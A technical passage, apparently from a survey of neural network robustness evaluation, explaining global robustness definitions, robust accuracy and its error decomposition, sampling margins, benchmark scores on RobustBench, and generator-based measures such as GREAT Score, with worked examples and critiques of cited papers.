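
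### Inputs that nobody will present

Nearly all of the 10^548 balls that cover the MNIST images contain only noise. Requiring good behaviour there seems pointless if the classifier will only be given digits. A single confident mistake on a meaningless image is also enough to violate the requirement or to raise the threshold that a verifier can guarantee.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen agree that their definition includes noise, but reply that restricting it to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of those inputs, which generally doesn't exist. Describing exactly which images show a digit, for example, would already solve much of the classification problem. The set of all inputs is a safe substitute because it contains every meaningful input.

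The reply works for proofs, because a requirement that holds for all inputs also holds for the meaningful ones, even though nobody can list them. It doesn't work for refutations, because the two inputs that violate the requirement may both be static. The counterexample for the activity network, for instance, is a pair of points in a box where 561 values vary independently, and the definition doesn't ensure that a moving person could produce either of them. People should look at a counterexample before rejecting a network because of it.

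A confidence threshold doesn't reliably exclude noise either. The standard networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied were more than 90% confident about huge numbers of noise-like images, so a robustness requirement with a threshold of 0.9 would still apply to those images.

The noise also matters more in some settings than in others. An attacker may be able to submit any file to a malware detector, so it is reasonable to require robustness on strange inputs there. But a camera fixed above a conveyor belt will never produce most of the images in its classifier's input space, so the noise matters less in that setting.

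*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* distinguishes between allowing every input, allowing only inputs that satisfy explicit constraints, and drawing inputs from a probability distribution. Constraints are practical when the inputs are measurements with known meanings. For example, an aircraft has a maximum speed, and a patient's age cannot be lower than the number of years since their first operation. Let ξ(x) mean that x satisfies the constraints. A verifier that can express ξ can add ξ(x₁) and ξ(x₂) to the conditions of any of the global definitions. If the constraints are correct, this removes impossible counterexamples without weakening the proof for real inputs.

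Nobody knows how to write such constraints for photographs. Researchers can instead learn a model of likely images from data, but the guarantee is then about what is likely under that model and no longer covers every image a camera could record.

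## Global robustness as an average over data

Requiring robustness at every input gives a meaningless image the same weight as a photograph the system will receive. The alternative is to draw inputs from the data, check local robustness at each one, and report how often it holds. Most published robustness scores are averages of this kind. They allow a classifier to fail at some inputs, such as those near a decision boundary. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition of global robustness and listed several averages alongside definitions that cover all inputs.

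### Robust accuracy and robust error

Let D be the distribution that produces inputs x with true labels y. With the corrupted-instance version of the local property, the robust accuracy of a classifier f at radius ε is

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the average is the probability that a random input passes. Robust error, also called robust risk, is 1 minus this probability.

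An input can fail because the classifier gets x itself wrong, or because it gets x right but some change within the radius flips the answer. No input can do both, so the two probabilities add up:

$$1-\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr[f(x)\ne y] + \Pr[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')\ne y \text{ for some } x' \text{ in the ball}].$$

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls these terms the classification risk and the boundary risk. At radius zero, the boundary risk is zero and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

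Five images for the two-pixel classifier show the split at an L-infinity radius of 0.08.

| Image | Score | People's label | Distance to the classifier's boundary | Result at radius 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | bright | 0.50 | robust |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | bright | 0.25 | robust |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.40 | bright | 0.10 | robust |
| (0.52, 0.5) | 0.06 | bright | 0.015 | correct, but a change can flip it |
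| (0.9, 0.05) | 0.75 | dark | counts as 0 | ordinary mistake |

On these images, the classifier's accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Half of the 40% robust error comes from ordinary mistakes, and the other half comes from correct answers that a change can flip.

The prediction-change version would give 80%, because the wrong label of (0.9, 0.05) is stable. The error-region version, which compares the classifier with people at every changed image, gives 60% here but can be much lower at larger radii. Li, Zhao and colleagues approximate the error-region risk by adding a third term to the two above, for correctly classified inputs that lie close to a true class boundary but not to the classifier's. The approximation assumes that the neighbourhoods of the two boundaries hardly overlap, which is false for any good classifier. A perfect classifier has an error-region risk of zero,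 but the formula counts every input near a boundary as a failure.

### Averaging distances instead

Robust accuracy depends on the chosen radius. Other measures start from the distance ρ(x) between an input and the nearest input with a different label. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, propose two statistics of this distance:

$$\text{frequency} = \Pr[\rho(x)\le\varepsilon], \qquad \text{severity} = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x)\mid\rho(x)\le\varepsilon].$$

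Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that fail within ε. It equals robust error, apart from ties at exactly ε, if misclassified inputs are given a distance of zero. The paper's own definition doesn't give them zero, so a wrong but stable answer counts as a success. Adversarial severity is the average distance of the failures within ε, so a smaller number means worse failures. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses "severity" for the average distance over all inputs, with no threshold, so severities from the two papers are not comparable.

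*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a measure close to that unrestricted average. It defines global robustness as the expected maximum safe radius over a test set, and measures the radius in L0, as a number of pixels. The paper's program tries changing every single pixel of an image, then every pair, then every group of three. If no change to any group of t pixels flips the label, the radius is at least t. For 20 MNIST digits, single pixels require 15,680 searches, and pairs would require about 6 million. The program therefore also looks for successful attacks, which give an upper bound on each radius. If the lower bounds average 2 pixels and the upper bounds average 6, the program can stop and report 4 ± 2.

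These measures can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose A has a radius of 0.1 at each of five inputs, while B has radii of 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 0.10 | 0.14 | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.08 | 100% | 40% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Frequency at 0.2 | 100% | 60% | B |
| Severity at 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | A |

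The reason is that the mean radius is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(x)] = \int_0^\infty \Pr[\rho(x)>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon.$$

A's curve stays at 100% up to 0.1 and then drops to zero, so its area is 0.10. B's curve is at 40% up to 0.3 and at 20% from there to 0.4, so its area is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. Extra distance at an input that was already safe adds as much to the mean as the same distance at an input that had no protection. Some of that extra distance may be harmful if it extends to images that people would label differently. Robust accuracy at a given radius is the right measure when a requirement specifies that radius. Otherwise, the whole curve is more informative than its area.

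Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, object to the mean radius because it depends on how many easy inputs the test set contains. In their sketch of two classes and two straight boundaries, the boundary that runs closer to the nearest examples has the larger mean radius. The smallest radius in the test set is no better a summary, since a single misclassified input makes it zero.

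Their remedy is to divide each radius by a measure of how easy the input is for the classifier. For a linear classifier with two labels, this measure is the winning score's lead over the other score, s. In L2, the two-pixel classifier then gets s/√10 divided by s, or 0.316, at every image it classifies correctly, so the result no longer depends on the choice of images. However, it now depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by ten changes no label or radius, but it lowers the result to 0.032. It also isn't clear that dependence on the data is a fault. A system that mostly receives difficult images is in more danger than one that receives easy ones, and an average over its own data should reflect that.

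### What a test set can establish

Nobody knows D exactly, so testers replace the expectation with the share of passes among n test inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the error. With a probability of at least 95%, the measured share lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. This margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 inputs, 1.9 for 5,000 and 1.4 for 10,000. Because it shrinks with the square root of n, a margin of one point takes about 18,400 inputs.

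The inequality assumes that the inputs are independent draws from D, which consecutive frames of a video are not. It also assumes that nobody used the test inputs to choose the classifier. If a team picks the best of 98 networks by their scores on the same 10,000 images, the margin must hold for all 98 at once, which widens it from 1.4 points to 2.0.

Rankings are also sensitive to the sample. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked ImageNet networks by their accuracy under attack on 10,000 randomly chosen images, and repeated this 100 times. The average ranking coefficient against the ranking on all 50,000 images was 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only 2,500 images, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, and left out one of the four standard attacks. It reports scores about half a point above RobustBench's. The margin of error with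 2,500 images is 2.7 points, so a half-point gap is too small to show a difference between networks tested in different ways. Two networks tested on identical images are easier to compare, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison.

The margin of error from sampling does not account for a change in the data. Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 75% on daytime images and 30% on night images, and the test set contains only daytime images. If a fifth of the images in use are taken at night, robust accuracy in use is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 30 = 66%. Testing on more daytime images would only make the 75% estimate more precise.

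### Attacks give too high a score, incomplete proofs too low

Because attacks can miss failures and incomplete verifiers can miss proofs, the two together bound the true share of robust inputs in a test set:

$$\text{share proved} \;\le\; \text{share truly robust} \;\le\; \text{share surviving attack}.$$

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which the same network's certified score changed with the verification method. A slow verifier certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining inputs, certified 36% in 72 minutes. The combination certified more partly because the slow verifier failed to reach an answer on some inputs that the fast one could handle. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, so the network's true robust accuracy was between 36% and 48%.

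Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If those percentages came from 1,000 inputs, the range for the whole distribution would be about 32% to 52%.

The choice of attack also affects the score. Reznik and colleagues list results for four ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. A ResNet-101 had an accuracy of 46.5% under a 100-step PGD attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack. A Swin-L, the most robust of the four, had accuracies of 63.9% and 62.3%. Using PGD, the weaker attack, therefore raised the score of the less robust network more, by 4.3 percentage points compared with 1.6.

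The bias is worst when developers train and test against one attack. Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from the L-BFGS search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. The new network looked more robust under L-BFGS, but not under their own, more accurate search. That search looks for the nearest failure within the region around x where the network is linear, a problem that a fast solver can handle. It can still miss a closer failure outside that region, so it too underestimates the frequency.

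### Current scores

RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack. In July 2026, Bunzel listed the best network in each of its four rankings.

| Data | Norm and radius | Robust accuracy | Ordinary mistakes | Correct, but the attack flips them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
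| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

The last two columns follow from each network's accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, more than half of the robust error comes from photographs the network gets wrong without any attack. Robust training is partly responsible. The best ordinary classifiers reach 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet, 12.2 points above this network, and 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points above the network in the top row.

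In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 with a score of 73.71%, up from about 71%. The current record is less than two points higher, and the newest network that Bunzel found on RobustBench also dates from 2024. These are the best scores on RobustBench, and there may be higher ones that it doesn't list.

RobustBench supplies a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, which *EasyRobust* (2025) also uses. The margin is therefore 1.9 points. The 62.3% that Reznik and colleagues reported in November 2026 comes from a different sample of 1,000 images, with a margin of 4.3 points, so it isn't evidence of a better network.

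All four leading networks use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after training that suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. AutoAttack was not designed for this step, so *MeanSparse* also tests an attack that tries to get around it. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but most of the gain in robustness appeared to remain. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a better attack on the much larger networks in the table.

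Each score applies to only one norm, so *Auto-ART* (2026) also tests ten networks from the L-infinity ranking for CIFAR-10 against L1 and L2 attacks.

### Drawing images from a generator

A test set is finite, and an organisation may be unable to share it. A generative model can supply as many new images as a tester wants. It turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), and so defines its own distribution over images.

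Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a separate generator $G_c$ for each class c. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class,

$$\Pr_z\big[f(G_c(z'))=c \text{ for every } z' \text{ with } \lVert z'-z\rVert\le\varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The ball is now around the random numbers z instead of the pixels. A small step in z might make a digit slightly rounder or more slanted, a change that would be large in a pixel norm. The generator also replaces the oracle, since every output of the generator for 8s counts as an 8.

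Fijalkow and Gupta tested that assumption by showing 100 generated digits to five people. The people identified 96 correctly, and the other four were "rubbish" or incorrectly identified. The paper therefore suggests 96% as the standard for matching human perception on such images. A classifier that scored 100% would give the intended label to images that people cannot read.

They could not measure robustness on this scale, because a single local proof took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes and a good estimate needs about 10,000 of them. Instead, they measured ordinary accuracy on generated images and separately searched for pairs of nearby z that the classifier labels differently, which took less than a minute.

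A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the generator that produces the images. Three classifiers with ordinary training scored about 99.8% on the MNIST test set and between 98.9% and 99.4% on images from a generator trained on the same kind of digits. They scored between 92.8% and 93.8% on images from a generator whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Fijalkow and Gupta write that networks with robust training did well on these images, but the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2%, about the same as the ordinary ones.

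In another experiment, two generators trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave nearly the same results. This shows that the outcome doesn't depend much on which digits from one source the generator is trained on. It gives little evidence about digits from another source, where the differences of six or seven points appeared.

The GREAT Score of Li, Chen and Ho averages a radius over generated images. If $f_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, each image G(z) gets the score

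$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{f_c(G(z))-\max_{k\ne c}f_k(G(z)),\;0\Big\}.$$

A classifier that assigns 90% probability to the right class and 10% to the next one gets a score of 1.253 × 0.8 = 1.00. Computing this score takes one run of the classifier and no attack, so an outsider can test an online service without access to its internals.

Li, Chen and Ho present a theorem stating that the average of these scores is a certified lower bound on the average L2 distance to a failure. As stated, the theorem cannot be true for every classifier. Multiplying the two-pixel classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves its labels and distances the same but makes its probabilities almost exactly 0 or 1, so (0.8, 0.6) gets a "certified" radius of 1.25. The real distance is 0.316, and no image in the square is more than 0.64 from the boundary. The formula needs a limit on how fast the probabilities can change. Averaging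 them over strong random noise, for example, would provide one.

The score is still useful for ranking networks quickly. On 17 CIFAR-10 networks, its ranking agreed closely with RobustBench's and took up to 2,000 times less computation. Li, Chen and Ho also describe how to calibrate the scores with distances from real attacks, which addresses the problem of scale.

The paper's second theorem requires about 32,000 sampled images to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Because every score lies between 0 and 1.253, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with only 290. Either way, the guarantee applies only to the kinds of images the generator produces. If it never produces a 7 with a bar through it, taking more samples will not test the classifier on one.

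Li, Zhao and colleagues prefer probabilistic programs, which are generators that experts partly design by hand, so that the images reflect knowledge about the structure of each class. They also relax the local property so that an input passes if at most a fraction t of the points in its ball are failures, and they plot how the fraction of passing inputs grows with t.

Measuring a very small t by random sampling would take too long, so the estimate uses multi-level splitting. This method starts with random changes, keeps those that come closest to flipping the label, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If each round keeps the tenth closest to flipping the label and a failure appears after six rounds, failures make up about one millionth of the ball. Tolerating that fraction makes sense for sensor noise, but less sense against an attacker who deliberately searches for failures.

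### Leaving out the images that people relabel

All the scores in the benchmark table assume that every image in the ball keeps its original label. With $\mathcal{O}$ as the labelling oracle, a version that excludes relabelled and meaningless images is

$$\mathrm{RA}^{\mathcal{O}}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ in the ball with } \mathcal{O}(x')=y\big].$$

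At an L-infinity radius of 0.28, the two-pixel classifier fails the usual test at (0.8, 0.6), because its label changes at a distance of 0.25. It passes this one, because every image in the ball that the classifier calls "dark" is also "dark" to people. The definition allows any answer on images that people label differently from the original. Requiring $f(x')=\mathcal{O}(x')$ wherever the oracle gives a real label fixes this, but it means consulting the oracle at every point.

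A classifier that always agrees with people scores 100% on either of these measures. On the usual measure, it fails at every input whose ball contains an image that people label differently. If 7% of inputs have such a ball, it scores 93%. A classifier that scores 97% must mislabel such images in the balls around at least 97 + 7 − 100 = 4% of inputs, because it keeps the input's label throughout those balls. Above 93%, a higher score therefore requires more mistakes, so training for 100% teaches the classifier to disagree with people.

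The 7% is roughly the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues counted as invalid at 8/255. Many of those images were unclear rather than recognisable as something else, so the ideal score on this benchmark is uncertain. Determining it would require searching for altered images that people label differently from the originals.

The adjusted score of 79.49% leaves out the 727 invalid images and their originals, whereas the expectation above excludes changed images but keeps the originals. A ball in which the attack found an unfair failure may also contain a fair one. The score would remain 73.71% if all 727 balls contained a fair failure, and would rise to (7,371 + 727)/10,000, or 80.98%, if none did. A tester can narrow this range by restarting the attack whenever people reject an image, until the attack finds a failure they accept or the tester gives up.

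### What an average hides

A classifier with a robust accuracy of 80% on nine classes and 20% on the tenth averages 74% if the classes are equally common, the same as a classifier that reaches 74% on every class. If the weak class makes up half of the images in use, the average drops to 50%. Fijalkow and Gupta avoid this problem by requiring the same minimum for each class, and the same rule can be applied to a test set. This requires more data, because the margin of error for each class depends on the number of images in that class. With 1,000 images per class, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, the margin is 4.3 points, or 5.5 if it must hold for all ten classes together.

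Rare kinds of input are harder to check. If one image in a thousand shows a pedestrian in a wheelchair, a test set of 10,000 has about ten such images. The classifier could fail on all of them and its average would drop by only 0.1 percentage points. Reporting their average separately doesn't help much, since the margin of error for ten images is 43 points. The tester has to collect more images of that kind and set a separate requirement for them.

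The average also assumes that the original image is drawn at random. An attacker who can choose the image needs only one on which the classifier fails. At a robust accuracy of 75.28%, the probability of at least one failure among ten randomly drawn images is 94%. This probability is more relevant than the average for a face recognition system that lets people try again with another photograph.
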